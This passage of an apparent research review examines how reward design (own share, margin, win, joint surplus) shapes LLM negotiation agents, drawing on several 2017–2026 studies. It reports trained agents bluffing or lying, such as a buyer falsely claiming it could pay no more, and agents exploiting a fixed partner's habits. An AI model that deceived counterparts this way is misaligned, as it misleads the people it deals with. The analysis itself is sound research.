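The natural remedy is to train the agent against a less accommodating partner. Chawla and colleagues later did this with own-share agents and tested them on people. The other possibility is to give the practice partner a firm minimum that it cannot go below, however often the agent asks.

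### A buyer rewarded for paying less

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (April 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a language model to buy products from Amazon listings. The buyer was a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model, and the seller was a frozen copy of the same model from before this training. The buyer had a private budget, the seller had a private cost, and both saw the list price. They had six rounds to negotiate. Each message contained private reasoning, some talk, and a formal move such as an offer or an acceptance. Software intercepted any move by the seller below its cost, so the buyer could not profit from the seller mistakenly agreeing to a loss.

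When the two agreed, the buyer received

reward = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

The division put cheap and expensive products on the same scale. A reward of 1 meant the buyer paid only the seller's cost, and 0 meant it paid its whole budget. Ending without a deal also earned 0. An offer above the budget, or a message in the wrong format, ended the game with a reward of −1. For some products the budget was below the cost, so any deal the seller could accept gave the buyer a negative reward.

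One test product was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24, which left $32.76 to divide. Before training, the buyer opened at $50. When the seller refused, the buyer offered its full $56, said this was its maximum, and earned a reward of 0. After training, it opened at $10, moved to $25 and then to $30, falsely said it could go no higher, and got the cologne for $30. That was $26 under its budget, so its reward was 26/32.76, or 0.79.

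The seller bargained weakly. It answered the $10 offer by volunteering that it couldn't go below $30, which gave the buyer a target. In its private reasoning, it briefly treated $25 as less than $23.24.

### Four phases of training

Each training iteration used 64 products, with eight negotiations per product, and the run lasted 60 iterations, or about 30,000 negotiations. The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. During the first 12 iterations, its opening offers fell steeply and its share of the surplus rose. It also almost stopped offering more than its budget, because of the penalty of −1.

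Between iterations 12 and 20, the opening offers were so low that sellers kept refusing or left. The deal rate fell to its lowest point in the run, and conversations were longest. The average reward stopped rising because a growing number of zero rewards offset a few very cheap purchases.

From iteration 20 to 30, the buyer raised its opening offers a little, and the deal rate recovered. After that the offers fell again, but this time the deal rate stayed at about 90%.

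Deadlocks discouraged this buyer from opening with extreme offers, a discouragement that Lewis and colleagues' agent never got from the imitator. The algorithm compares eight negotiations over the same product. Suppose six open with an extreme offer, of which five fail and one earns 0.9, and two open more mildly and earn 0.6 each. The group average is 0.26, so both mild games and the one successful extreme game are above average, while the five failed games are below it. Training therefore moves the buyer towards the mild opening. This works only if extreme offers do fail, and the seller's enforced cost limit guaranteed that some would.

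Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion, saying the buyer could open lower because it had learned to talk the seller down. This may be right, but they ran no experiment that kept the offers fixed and changed only the words. Better pacing of the offers could produce the same curves. In the one-price game from the theory, a seller rewarded for its own share loses half of its possible sales because a rejected price ends the game. A buyer with six messages, however, can open at $10 without losing the sale if it raises its offer in time.

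### The trained buyer against GPT-5.4

On 128 new products, with the same seller as in training, the trained buyer averaged a reward of 0.766. The best untrained competitor, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, averaged 0.402. Their deal rates were almost the same, at 92.0% and 91.8%, so the difference came almost entirely from price. The trained buyer took 84% of the surplus in its deals, while GPT-5.4 took 44%. The trained buyer, a 30-billion-parameter model, had earned only 0.013 before training, so most of its bargaining ability came from training with this reward.

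Liu and colleagues then made GPT-5.4 the seller. The trained buyer earned 0.408 and closed 75.0% of its deals, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer earned 0.182 but closed 91.4%.

The results table for this test lists 0.408 as both the trained buyer's average reward and its share of the surplus per completed deal. Both can't be right, because if a quarter of the negotiations ended at zero and the rest averaged 0.408, the average reward would be about 0.31. The appendix repeats both figures with identical error margins, so it doesn't resolve the conflict. The "share" in this table is probably an average over all negotiations, including failures, which would explain other rows. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning, for example, has a listed share of 0.161 and broke its budget in 1.6% of negotiations. Subtracting the penalties from that share gives roughly its listed reward of 0.146. Several more rows fit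 the same pattern. If this reading is correct, the trained buyer took about 54% of the surplus per completed deal (0.408/0.75), and GPT-5.4 took about 20%.

When the two sides bargain only over price, a deal creates the same surplus at any price: the buyer's budget minus the seller's cost. A lower price moves money from the seller to the buyer, and if they reach no deal, the whole surplus is lost. If every product counts equally and a deal was possible for each, the deal rate is therefore also the fraction of the available surplus that the two sides realise. Subtracting the buyer's share from that fraction gives the seller's share.

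| Seller | Buyer | Buyer gets | Seller gets | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller from training | Trained buyer | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| Seller from training | GPT-5.4 | 40% | 52% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Trained buyer | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 18% | 73% | 9% |

Against the seller it had practised with, the trained buyer's gains came entirely from the seller's share, and the combined total did not fall. Against the unfamiliar seller, the buyer gained 23 points compared with GPT-5.4 and the seller lost 39, so the combined total fell by 16.

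When both sides' limits are private, no voluntary, unsubsidised bargaining procedure can always complete every worthwhile trade. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that establishes this. But GPT-5.4 managed 91% with the same seller and products, so most of the trained buyer's failures were avoidable.

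The buyer had little reason to avoid these failed deals. If it had closed those 16 percentage points of deals on the terms that GPT-5.4 typically got, about 20% of the surplus, and changed nothing else, its own reward would have risen by only 0.03. The seller would have gained 0.13, which an own-share reward does not count. In Deal or No Deal, a hard bargainer could make up for some of its failed deals by finding better swaps in the others. A price negotiation has no swaps, so nothing offsets the joint surplus lost when a deal fails.

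### Sellers with several buyers

A seller with three interested buyers can lose two of them and still make a sale, so it gives up less by refusing an offer than it would with only one buyer. In a two-party negotiation, the no-deal payoff is zero, so an own-share agent should eventually accept any gain. When other buyers are waiting, the no-deal payoff in each conversation is the profit the seller can expect from the rest. If one buyer offers $40 above cost and there is a 60% chance that another will pay $80 above cost, waiting is worth $48, so the seller should turn down the $40, even though a transcript of that conversation alone would look like a failed negotiation.

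In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, published in July, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller for this situation. The seller had one item, three buyers in separate conversations, and seven messages in total, with at most three to any one buyer. One buyer had a low budget, one a medium budget, and one a budget at or above the list price, but the seller didn't know which was which. The buyers were frozen copies of the trained buyer from the April paper, so they bargained hard. Their opening offers were fixed at 25% to 30% of the list price so the offers wouldn't reveal their budgets. The seller's reward was its profit divided by the gap between its cost and the list price, capped at 1. No deal earned 0, and a sale below cost earned −1.

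This seller learned things in a different order from the April buyer. In the first 12 steps it learned not to sell below cost, which it had been doing in about a quarter of its games. Up to step 30 it closed more and more deals, at prices barely above cost. After that, its prices rose and it got better at finding the buyer with the biggest budget. The starting points may explain the difference. The untrained April buyer already closed 73% of its deals, but on poor terms, so the quickest way to raise its reward was to get better prices, whereas the untrained seller closed only 36% and could raise its reward fastest by closing more deals.

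One of the test products was a stroller accessory that cost the seller $18.75 and listed at $34.99. The untrained seller spoke to only one of the three buyers and accepted $19, for a reward of 0.015. The trained seller quoted the list price to all three. Two barely raised their offers. The third went from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted, for a reward of 0.85.

Over the whole test set, the trained seller earned 0.580 and made a sale in 82.8% of its games, compared with 0.123 and 68.0% for GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model. The trained seller sold to the highest-budget buyer in 99.5% of its sales. GPT-5.1 did so in 38%, although it contacted more buyers. Total surplus rises with more sales and with sales to buyers who have larger budgets, so training the seller on its own share increased the total as well as that share.

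A second test had five buyers with randomly drawn budgets, nine messages, and no restriction on opening offers. The trained seller still earned more than GPT-5.1, 0.540 to 0.400, but it closed only 70.7% of its games, compared with 95.1% for GPT-5.1. Liu and colleagues call this strategic selectivity. It benefited the seller, but GPT-5.1 probably created more total surplus. The trained seller sold to the buyer with the highest budget in 50% of games and to another buyer in 21%, compared with 44% and 51% for GPT-5.1. With these figures, GPT-5.1 created more in total if a sale to another buyer creates more than a fifth of the surplus of a sale to the top buyer. That seems likely, since the second-highest of five random budgets is usually not far below the highest.

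In *Learning to Sell* (September 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues gave the seller three substitutable products and three buyers, each of whom would buy at most one. Selling at a low price early on now uses up both an item and a buyer who might have paid well for a different item. The reward was the seller's total margin as a fraction of what it would earn by selling everything at list price, again with −1 for breaking the rules.

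The seller's deal rate fell during the first 20 training steps, as the seller learned to refuse low opening offers, and recovered once the counteroffers improved. The trained seller sold 64.7% of its items for an average reward of 0.407, while GPT-5.4 sold 78.1% and earned 0.309. The best untrained model, the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6, earned 0.379, so the trained seller's lead over it was small. The lead grew to between 0.09 and 0.14 in six altered markets with, for example, more buyers or an unfamiliar type of product.

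Much of the trained seller's advantage came from matching buyers with items. It eventually offered 84% of the buyer–item pairs in the most profitable assignment, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Matching was not an explicit part of the reward, but good matches raised the margin. Fewer sales reduce total surplus and better matches increase it, so the own-share seller's higher reward does not show whether the total rose or fell.

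### Rigid or firm

A rigid agent and a firm one both open with a high demand, so their opening demands don't distinguish them. Only the firm agent gives way once it would lose more by holding out than by conceding.

Bergemann and colleagues show that a seller can open high without losing deals. They ran 15,000 price negotiations among five language models from 2025, none of which they had trained to bargain. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up on average 55% of its remaining margin per round. It took 77% of the surplus and closed 95.6% of the feasible deals, both the highest among sellers. The seller that conceded most slowly, Gemini 2.5 Pro, took 73% and closed the fewest, 91.7%. Among buyers, though, the fastest to concede, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had both the smallest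 share and the lowest deal rate.

By this standard the own-share agent from 2017 was rigid, at least with people. The April buyer is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues also tested it against its usual seller with added instructions to beg, to insult the buyer, or to refuse almost every offer. It closed 77% of deals with the begging seller, compared with 89% for GPT-5.4. But with the seller that refused almost everything, it closed 40%, compared with under 7% for GPT-5.4, which it could not have done without ever conceding. Its share per completed deal, calculated from the rewards and deal rates, was about 91% with the begging seller, 54% with GPT-5.4 and a third with the stubborn one.

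So the buyer makes concessions, but these figures don't show that it judges when to make them. A buyer that raised its offers on a fixed timetable, say $10, then $25, then $30, would also pay little to a seller who accepts early and more to one who holds out. It would fail whenever the six rounds ran out before its offers reached the seller's limit. The 25% failure rate with GPT-5.4 fits that explanation, but it also fits a buyer that misjudges an unfamiliar seller, or one that risks losing the deal for a chance at a much better price. The buyer's last offer in each failed negotiation would help to separate these possibilities. If it was usually far below the budget, the buyer lost deals when it could easily have afforded to offer more.

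The 2017 agent and the April buyer had the same reward, their own payoff or zero for no deal, so the difference between them must have another source, probably the practice partner. The 2017 agent practiced against an imitator that had no limit and could usually be worn down. The April seller had a cost that the software enforced, so greedy offers failed often enough for training to correct them. But the buyer learned how far it could push that particular seller. When GPT-5.4 took over as the seller, the trained buyer's deal rate dropped by 17 points, while GPT-5.4's own deal rate as a buyer hardly changed. Having several buyers also matters, because some refusals that would be mistakes between two parties become correct.

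Training can also make an agent concede too readily. Bergemann and colleagues first had two smaller Qwen3 models imitate negotiations between copies of another language model, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. They then applied reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1 as a fixed opponent, which restored the rate of deals but erased much of the gain in share. They attribute this to their reward, which combined the outcome with points for following the protocol and did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance. The April reward made that distinction by giving a negative number for a loss-making deal and zero for walking away.

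None of the three papers by Liu and colleagues reports a test on people, and none of their agents negotiates a second time with the same counterpart, when its earlier conduct might count against it. The 2017 agent also looked safer in tests with the imitator, where its deal rate was 90%, than in tests with people, where it was 67%.

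## Rewarding a win or a margin over the other side

Lewis and colleagues' 2017 agent with both training and rollouts finished an average of 0.4 points ahead of its human opponents, while the imitator it started from finished 1.1 points behind. A developer choosing among the four versions by margin would have picked this agent, although it had the lowest deal rate.

### What a failed negotiation scores

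When two parties bargain over a price, a deal creates a fixed surplus S. A party that gets x of it leaves S − x to the other, so its margin is 2x − S. With no deal the margin is zero, the same as for an even split. Halving every margin and adding S/2 doesn't change an agent's preferences, and it turns the reward into x for a deal and S/2 for no deal. A margin reward in price bargaining is therefore equivalent to an own-share reward that also gives the agent half the surplus when there is no deal.

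A win reward typically gives 1 for ending ahead, 0 for ending behind and 1/2 for a draw. A failed negotiation that leaves both sides with nothing counts as a draw. An agent offered a deal that gives it 6 points and the other side 7 therefore scores 0 if it accepts and 1/2 if it refuses and the negotiation fails. An agent that is already ahead at 7–6 earns no extra reward for improving the deal to 9–2.

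An evaluator can also compute the win rate over completed deals only. A failed negotiation then has no effect on the score at all.

The one-price game from the theory, with a zero-cost seller and a buyer rewarded for its own share, shows how much these rules differ. In a sale at price p, the seller gains more than the buyer whenever the buyer's value is below 2p.

| Price = chance of no sale | Seller's payoff | Average margin | Win score, no sale = 1/2 | Wins among completed sales |
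|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.167 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.085 | 0.55 | 100% |

The margin is highest at a price of 2/3. The win score is highest at 1/2, because at that price the seller already comes out ahead in every sale and a higher price only loses sales. This is also the price that maximizes the seller's own share. That match depends on how this game distributes the buyer's values, but the example shows that a win reward can lead to a lower price than a margin reward. If failed sales are left out, the seller wins every time at any price from 1/2 upwards, even at a price where nine in ten sales fail. The average margin per completed sale is an even worse guide, since it equals (3p − 1)/2 and keeps rising with the price.

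A designer could instead score a failure to agree as a loss for both sides. An agent that is behind then gets 0 whether it accepts or refuses, which removes the reward for refusing but gives it no reason to accept. The game also stops being zero-sum.

### Win rates and Elo ratings in benchmarks

Developers also use these rules when they compare finished models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Game Arena, a platform from Google DeepMind and Kaggle on which 39 language models play ten games. One game, Bargaining, is much like Deal or No Deal, with alternating formal proposals and a score of zero for both sides if they run out of turns.

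The paper classifies Bargaining as general-sum, meaning that both players can gain. The rating system nevertheless reduces each game to a win, draw or loss worth 1, 1/2 or 0, so one model's score is always 1 minus the other's. It then fits Elo ratings, the scale familiar from chess, on which a lead of D points predicts an average score of

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest Bargaining rating, 43 points above GPT-5.5 and 317 above GPT-5.4 mini, the lowest-rated model. Its expected score is therefore 56% against GPT-5.5 and 86% against GPT-5.4 mini. The same 39 models are much further apart in chess, where their ratings span 1,648 points. Frequent draws or luck in which items each side values would compress the Bargaining ratings in this way.

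Draws seem to be frequent. In 22 Bargaining games between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus won 2, Sol won 8 and 12 were drawn. Sol's score is 64% if each draw counts as half a win and 80% if draws are left out. Plomecka and colleagues give no separate rule for failed negotiations, so a 0–0 breakdown presumably counts as a draw, as does a deal in which both sides earn 7. The two models would have earned a combined 168 points from the 12 draws if all were 7–7 deals, and none if all were breakdowns.

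Under this scoring, a model that refused every proposal would draw all its games and end up near the middle of the Bargaining ratings without earning a point. Another model might reach a deal in nine games out of ten with some opponent, always getting 6 points to the opponent's 7. It would earn 5.4 points per game, but its score would be only 5%, which would put it about 512 Elo points below that opponent. The model that refused every proposal would score 50% and be rated level with the same opponent.

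Wins make sense as a measure because points from chess, poker and bargaining have no common scale. But for bargaining, the average payoff and the deal rate should be reported with the rating. Several evaluations report such figures. In *PieArena* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 took the largest share of the pie in multi-issue negotiations, 59%, with a deal rate of 94%. GPT-5.2 had the highest deal rate, 98%, and took 50%. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) gives average sale prices alongside win rates, which helps distinguish narrow defeats from heavy ones. GPT-4 Turbo, an old model that did well on conventional benchmarks, won only about 8% of its games as a seller.

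The match rate matters especially in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), which ran a tournament against fixed rivals. The model deepseek-r1:70b reached a match in 2.5% of its negotiations, compared with 38% to 100% for the other language models. It was still one of only four with a statistically significant win over the weakest hand-designed rival. The paper attributes the low match rate to the test setup, because a longer time limit or more graphics memory might have changed it.

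Counting only deals has the opposite weakness, because an agent can raise its deal rate by conceding everything. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) uses the percentage of deals over 20 games as its main measure. It also counts how often an agent proposes a deal below its own minimum, which would reveal when an agent concedes too much.

### GPT-3.5 trained on three rewards

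Liao and colleagues made the most direct comparison of margin rewards with the alternatives. They trained GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal separately at λ = 0, 1 and −1, and told the model which objective it was playing for. In each round they fine-tuned it on its own above-average games, as described earlier. For λ = 0 and 1, they also collected 1,175 games between people and various versions of the model, and paid the people mainly by the points they earned.

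The table shows results before and after up to ten rounds of training. Scores are training rewards, so the λ = 1 scores are sums of both players' points.

| Measure | λ = 0, own share | λ = 1, joint surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Score with itself | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| Score with people | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Agreement with itself | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Agreement with people | 13.3% → 76.5% | 32.7% → 64.0% |
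| Pareto-optimal with itself | 2.2% → 46.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% |
| Pareto-optimal with people | 8.9% → 49.0% | 16.3% → 38.0% |

Untrained GPT-4 averaged 4.3 and 8.8 in self-play, so the trained GPT-3.5 outscored a stronger model. Most of the improvement came from learning to finish the game. The untrained GPT-3.5 invented items, contradicted its own offers and submitted proposals that didn't match its partner's. At λ = 0, it scored about 6 points per completed deal in self-play both before and after training (the average score divided by the agreement rate). In games with people, scores rose with more rounds of training, but the correlation disappeared when Liao and colleagues excluded games that scored zero.

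The joint-surplus model did learn to make better deals with its copy, since the same division gives a rise from about 10 points to 13. Much of that improvement did not carry over to games with people, only 38% of which ended in a Pareto-optimal deal. The 11.6 in the table is also a peak from before the tenth round, by which time the model reached agreement with people in only 64% of games. The best possible average in this game is 15, so its score must have dropped to roughly 9.6 or less.

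Training at λ = 0 made the conversations shorter and reduced their vocabulary. Long arguments tended to break down and end with a score of zero, so the filter would have removed them. At λ = 1 the conversations grew much longer, and the models often shared their exact item values with each other. This makes sense when both sides receive the same reward, but people sometimes didn't finish reading the long messages and then entered the wrong division, which accounts for some of the failures at λ = 1.

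The model did not learn to bluff under either reward, unlike the own-share agents of 2017. The share of messages that lied about values, proposed impossible divisions or contradicted an agreement fell from 27% to 6% at λ = 0, and from 24% to 4% at λ = 1. Liao and colleagues classified the messages with GPT-4, whose labels matched their own on 92 of 100 sampled messages.

The model trained at λ = −1 learned to reach agreements with its copy, but in preliminary games with people it failed to agree roughly 95% of the time. Liao and colleagues therefore didn't run a full human study for this reward. Instead, they had each round's model play 100 games against GPT-4, and found no improvement there either. The model failed because it used the code described earlier, entering the *other* player's share, which works only between copies.

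### How much of the failure comes from the reward

In theory, an ideal margin agent refuses any deal that leaves it behind the other side. The 95% failure rate does not confirm this, because the model was trying to close deals and entering the wrong items. The training method could also hardly have taught it to refuse. At λ = −1, the average score is always zero and a failed negotiation also scores zero, so the filter never kept failed negotiations as examples. It also removed losing dialogues, so the model never learned what to avoid.

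Liao and colleagues blame a sparse training signal. Few games ended in agreement, so the model had few examples to learn from, and an odd habit in a handful of them could come to dominate its play. Preliminary experiments with the open models Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B suggest that sparsity alone can make this method fail. Both models scored above zero too rarely to improve even after the first round.

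The reward left fewer dialogues to train on, though. If 6.8% of the 500 games in a round end in agreement, as they did for the other two rewards before training, that gives 34 games and 68 dialogues, one from each player's side. At λ = 0 or 1, nearly all 68 beat the average and become training examples. At λ = −1, only the winner of each game beats the average, leaving at most 34. Liao and colleagues partly made up for this by also keeping agreements that scored zero, in which both players had equal points. They also suspect that the aggressive objective led to fewer agreements.

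The margin reward has a second effect that more data would not remove. In the sample pool from the beginning, suppose the players agree that A gets the hats and the ball and B gets the books, for payoffs of 7–6. If each then enters the other's share, the game gives A the books, worth 3 to A, and B the hats and the ball, worth 4 to B.

| Reward | Correct entries (A, B) | Swapped entries (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
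| λ = 0 | 7, 6 | 3, 4 |
| λ = 1 | 13, 13 | 7, 7 |
| λ = −1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Swapping lowers both players' scores, so at λ = 0 and λ = 1 the filter tends to discard the swapped games once the average has risen. At λ = −1 the loss cancels out, so one player still wins by a point, and the filter keeps that player's dialogue just as it would have kept the other's. The margin reward therefore doesn't favour correct entries over swapped ones, as long as both copies do the same thing. Liao and colleagues don't make this argument, but it would explain why the code persisted under this reward in particular.

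A cleaner test would start the λ = −1 training from a model that could already reach agreements. Liao and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 300 successful human dialogues for λ = 0, and on a comparable number of GPT-4 dialogues for each of λ = 0 and λ = 1. Before any self-play, the versions trained on GPT-4's dialogues scored 4.2 (λ = 0) and 11.0 (λ = 1) with people. The best round of self-play raised these scores to 5.8 and 11.7. Liao and colleagues reported no such run for the margin reward.

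### Zero-sum self-play on a trading game

More recent work suggests that language models can learn from a zero-sum reward if the training method suits it. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters through self-play on tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker, and a game called Simple Negotiation. (They are a different group from the Liu, Chen and colleagues who trained the Amazon buyer.) They mainly wanted to improve general reasoning, and the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

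In Simple Negotiation, two players hold wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, which they value differently, and trade through offers and counteroffers. Trades can benefit both players, but the training reward, given only at the end, is 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for a draw. The paper doesn't specify how a game with no trades is scored. If the winner is the player whose holdings gained more value, such a game must be a draw.

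Training on this game alone raised the model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, from 15.6% to 39.1%. A model trained on all three games won 33.2%. It also won 31.0% with eight resources instead of the five it had practised with, compared with 8.7% for a model that had imitated expert games. So the habits these models learned worked against an outside opponent, unlike the code in GPT-3.5. However, an instruction-tuned model with no game training won 46.2%, so the gains were over a weak starting point. Another table in the paper gives a win rate of 56.3% at the end of training, but its negotiation figures are all multiples of one sixteenth, so they probably come from about 16 games.

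The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. SPIRAL's method used 128 samples in each of 400 steps, roughly 51,000 in all, while Liao and colleagues used 5,000 games over ten rounds. SPIRAL's method also learned from losses, not just wins. The result still counts against the view that a zero-sum reward makes a language model useless outside self-play. It provides little evidence about breakdowns, because Liu, Yu and colleagues report win rates but not how often the players traded or how much value their trades created.

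A zero-sum reward is practical for training through self-play because the opponent improves along with the model, so it never becomes too easy. In one comparison, a model in self-play won 51% to 52% of its games against its version from 16 steps earlier, throughout training. The win rate of a model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from 0% to 62.5%, which Liu, Yu and colleagues take as a sign that it was exploiting that opponent's habits. Agents rewarded for their own share also exploited the habits of fixed partners.

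The reward signal still needs correcting, because one model plays both sides and receives opposite rewards for the same game. Liu, Yu and colleagues keep a separate running average of rewards for each role in each game and subtract it from the reward, so that a player who wins only because it moved first gets less credit. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 steps and its score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%.

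### What the zero-sum guarantee is worth

The theoretical case for margin rewards rests on the minimax theorem. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average reward against any opponent, and one player's guaranteed amount is the negative of the other's. Liao and colleagues note that self-play is guaranteed to find optimal strategies in some zero-sum games, given enough model capacity and computing power. These strategies are also interchangeable, so two agents that learn theirs in separate training runs still get their guaranteed average rewards when they meet. These guarantees don't hold in general for the other rewards, under which two agents can each bargain perfectly with their own training partner but fail with each other.

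In bargaining, though, the minimax guarantee is of little use. Under a margin reward, either player can secure zero by refusing every deal. Because the rewards sum to zero, neither can guarantee more, so the game's value is zero whatever the items are worth to each side. An agent that never agrees to a deal therefore plays a minimax strategy, with zero exploitability as measured by the margin and a payoff of zero.

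Communication also loses its purpose. Liao and colleagues cite a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel for the point that fully rational players in a zero-sum game gain nothing from communicating. If an opponent who only wants to win offers a trade, it presumably expects to gain more than the other side, so the offer is itself a reason to refuse. A margin agent can come out ahead only when its opponent makes a mistake. This reward therefore trains agents to find mistakes, which may be why it can improve a model's reasoning without making trades more valuable.

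The guarantee does protect an agent from lopsided deals. If the other side offers it 2 points and keeps 9, agreeing gives an own-share agent 2 but a margin agent −7, so the margin agent walks away. An opponent that knows this has to offer more or get nothing. Testing whether people would offer more, or would leave as many did in 2017, would take a margin-trained agent that can reliably close the deals it wants. GPT-3.5 at λ = −1 could not do that, and Liu, Yu and colleagues tested their negotiators only against other models.

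## Rewarding joint surplus

Under a margin reward, an agent has reason to distrust anything the other side tells it. A joint-surplus reward removes that reason, because an agent that misleads its partner about its own values lowers its own reward too.

In the sample pool, the best total is 13 points, with the books going to B and the hats to A. If A pretends to value the books highly, and B believes this and settles for the ball alone, A's payoff rises from 7 to 9, B's falls from 6 to 1, and the total drops from 13 to 10. The lie would raise A's reward by 2 points under an own-share design but lower it by 3 under a joint-surplus design. A joint-surplus reward also encourages honest disclosure, because an agent that knows both sets of values can find the best division for the pair.

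### When only the price is open

As in the ultimatum game, a joint-surplus reward doesn't favor any particular split of a fixed total. In the cologne negotiation described earlier, a price of $10 means the seller loses $13.24 and the buyer gains $46, yet the joint surplus is still $32.76. An agent trained on this reward therefore needs a separate rule to keep it within its own limit.

Suppose a training algorithm compares eight negotiations over the cologne, and all eight end in a sale, at prices from $24 to $55. All eight earn the same reward, so none differs from the average and the algorithm changes nothing. If two of the eight fail, the algorithm reinforces the moves in the other six, including whatever prices they reached. The surest way to avoid failures is to accept the first offer, which lets whichever side pushes harder set the price.

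### What messages add

When there are several kinds of goods to divide, some deals earn a higher joint reward than others, and the agents have useful information to share. Cao and colleagues tested whether small networks would learn to share it. Each pool held up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries, and each agent had a private value from 0 to 10 for one unit of each kind. Pairs of agents trained for 500,000 rounds of 128 games, with each agent rewarded either for its own points or for the pair's total. The researchers repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds.

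The agents had two possible channels. The proposal channel showed an agent the exact division its partner proposed. The message channel carried messages of up to six symbols from an alphabet of eleven initially meaningless symbols. When the proposal channel was closed, an agent still recorded a proposal on its turn, but its partner had to accept or decline without seeing it.

The table gives the average fraction of the maximum joint surplus that the pairs reached.

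| Open channels | Own-share pairs | Joint-surplus pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.81–0.95 (middle half of games) | 0.93 |
| Messages only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Neither | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Most of the gap between 0.75 and 0.99 came from the reward rather than the messages. The gap was already 0.18 when the agents could not communicate, and messages added 0.04 for the joint-surplus pairs and nothing for the own-share pairs.

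Joint-surplus agents can do so well in silence because a simple rule captures most of the available value. If both agents' values for an item are equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, giving each item to the agent that values it more produces an average of about 6.8 per item, which is the maximum. An agent that takes everything gets an average of 5, or 73% of the maximum. If it instead keeps only items worth more than 5 to it and gives the rest away, the two agents together get about 6.4, or 93%. A joint-surplus agent can learn this rule without knowing anything about its partner. An own-share agent has no reason to give anything away. In the own-share pairs with only messages, one side or the other took the whole pool, which should produce about the 0.75 they scored.

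The silent pairs may also have communicated a little. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that agents in such games can pass information through the number of turns they take, whatever their messages contain. The silent joint-surplus pairs averaged 2.27 turns. The average would have been 2 if the second agent had always accepted the first hidden proposal, so it sometimes declined, and the first agent may have learned something about the second agent's values from those refusals.

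The messages did carry information, though. Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the agents' private values from the messages and the pool. For joint-surplus pairs, it predicted the second agent's values correctly 81% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, but the first agent's only 26% of the time. For own-share pairs, it did little better than chance for either agent. So only one agent in a joint-surplus pair disclosed its values, and the other used them to choose the division.

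In one game, the first agent valued the single strawberry at 9 and the second valued it at 10. The first agent initially claimed it and all the cherries, but dropped the strawberry from its proposal after a message from the second agent. This raised the total by 1 point. Messages are useful mainly when the agents' values are this close, since the simple rule gets the allocation right when they are far apart. Messages also reduced the standard deviation across games from 0.11 to 0.02.

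With both channels open, the joint-surplus pairs did worse than with messages alone, and slightly worse than with no channel at all. Cao and colleagues suspect that the agents came to rely on proposals early, because proposals have a meaning from the start, and never agreed on what the symbols meant. Rewarding joint surplus removes the motive to hide information, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will learn how to share it.

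### A known deadline

Cao and colleagues also reported results for a fixed limit of ten turns, which they had abandoned because it encouraged stalling. Under this limit, pairs of agents rewarded for their own share used 9.99 turns on average and reached 0.76 of the maximum when they could only exchange proposals. With both channels open, they stalled just as long and also reached 0.76, compared with 0.87 under the random deadline.

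Joint-surplus pairs with proposals also took about nine turns, but they reached 0.96, up from 0.93 with the random deadline. A lopsided last offer earns them nothing extra. Cao and colleagues think these pairs used the additional turns to signal their values through their proposals. Without proposals, the fixed deadline hurt joint-surplus pairs too. Silent pairs fell from 0.95 to 0.85, and pairs with only messages fell from 0.99 to 0.95. Messages therefore added 0.10 with the fixed deadline, compared with 0.04 with the random one.

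### Partners of mixed prosociality

These pairs had trained only with each other, and both sides had the same reward. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of ten, in which either one or five members were rewarded for joint surplus and the rest for their own share. They then tested the agent only against the members rewarded for joint surplus.

An own-share agent got between 76% and 88% of the most it could have gained when it could see proposals but not who it was playing. When each community member had a name tag, it got 95% to 100%, presumably because the tags let it make its largest demands only of the partners who would accept them. With messages alone, it got at least 97% even without tags, which is unsurprising because its partners were accepting divisions they could not see.

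Joint-surplus agents paired with joint-surplus members of the community reached 0.90 to 0.98 of the maximum total. They learned to use messages in only one setting, and there the agent's partners developed different codes, so symbols common with one partner were not especially common with another. The 0.99 from the first experiment therefore applies to two agents that developed a private code together, which a stranger with the same reward wouldn't know.

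### Paying only for efficient deals

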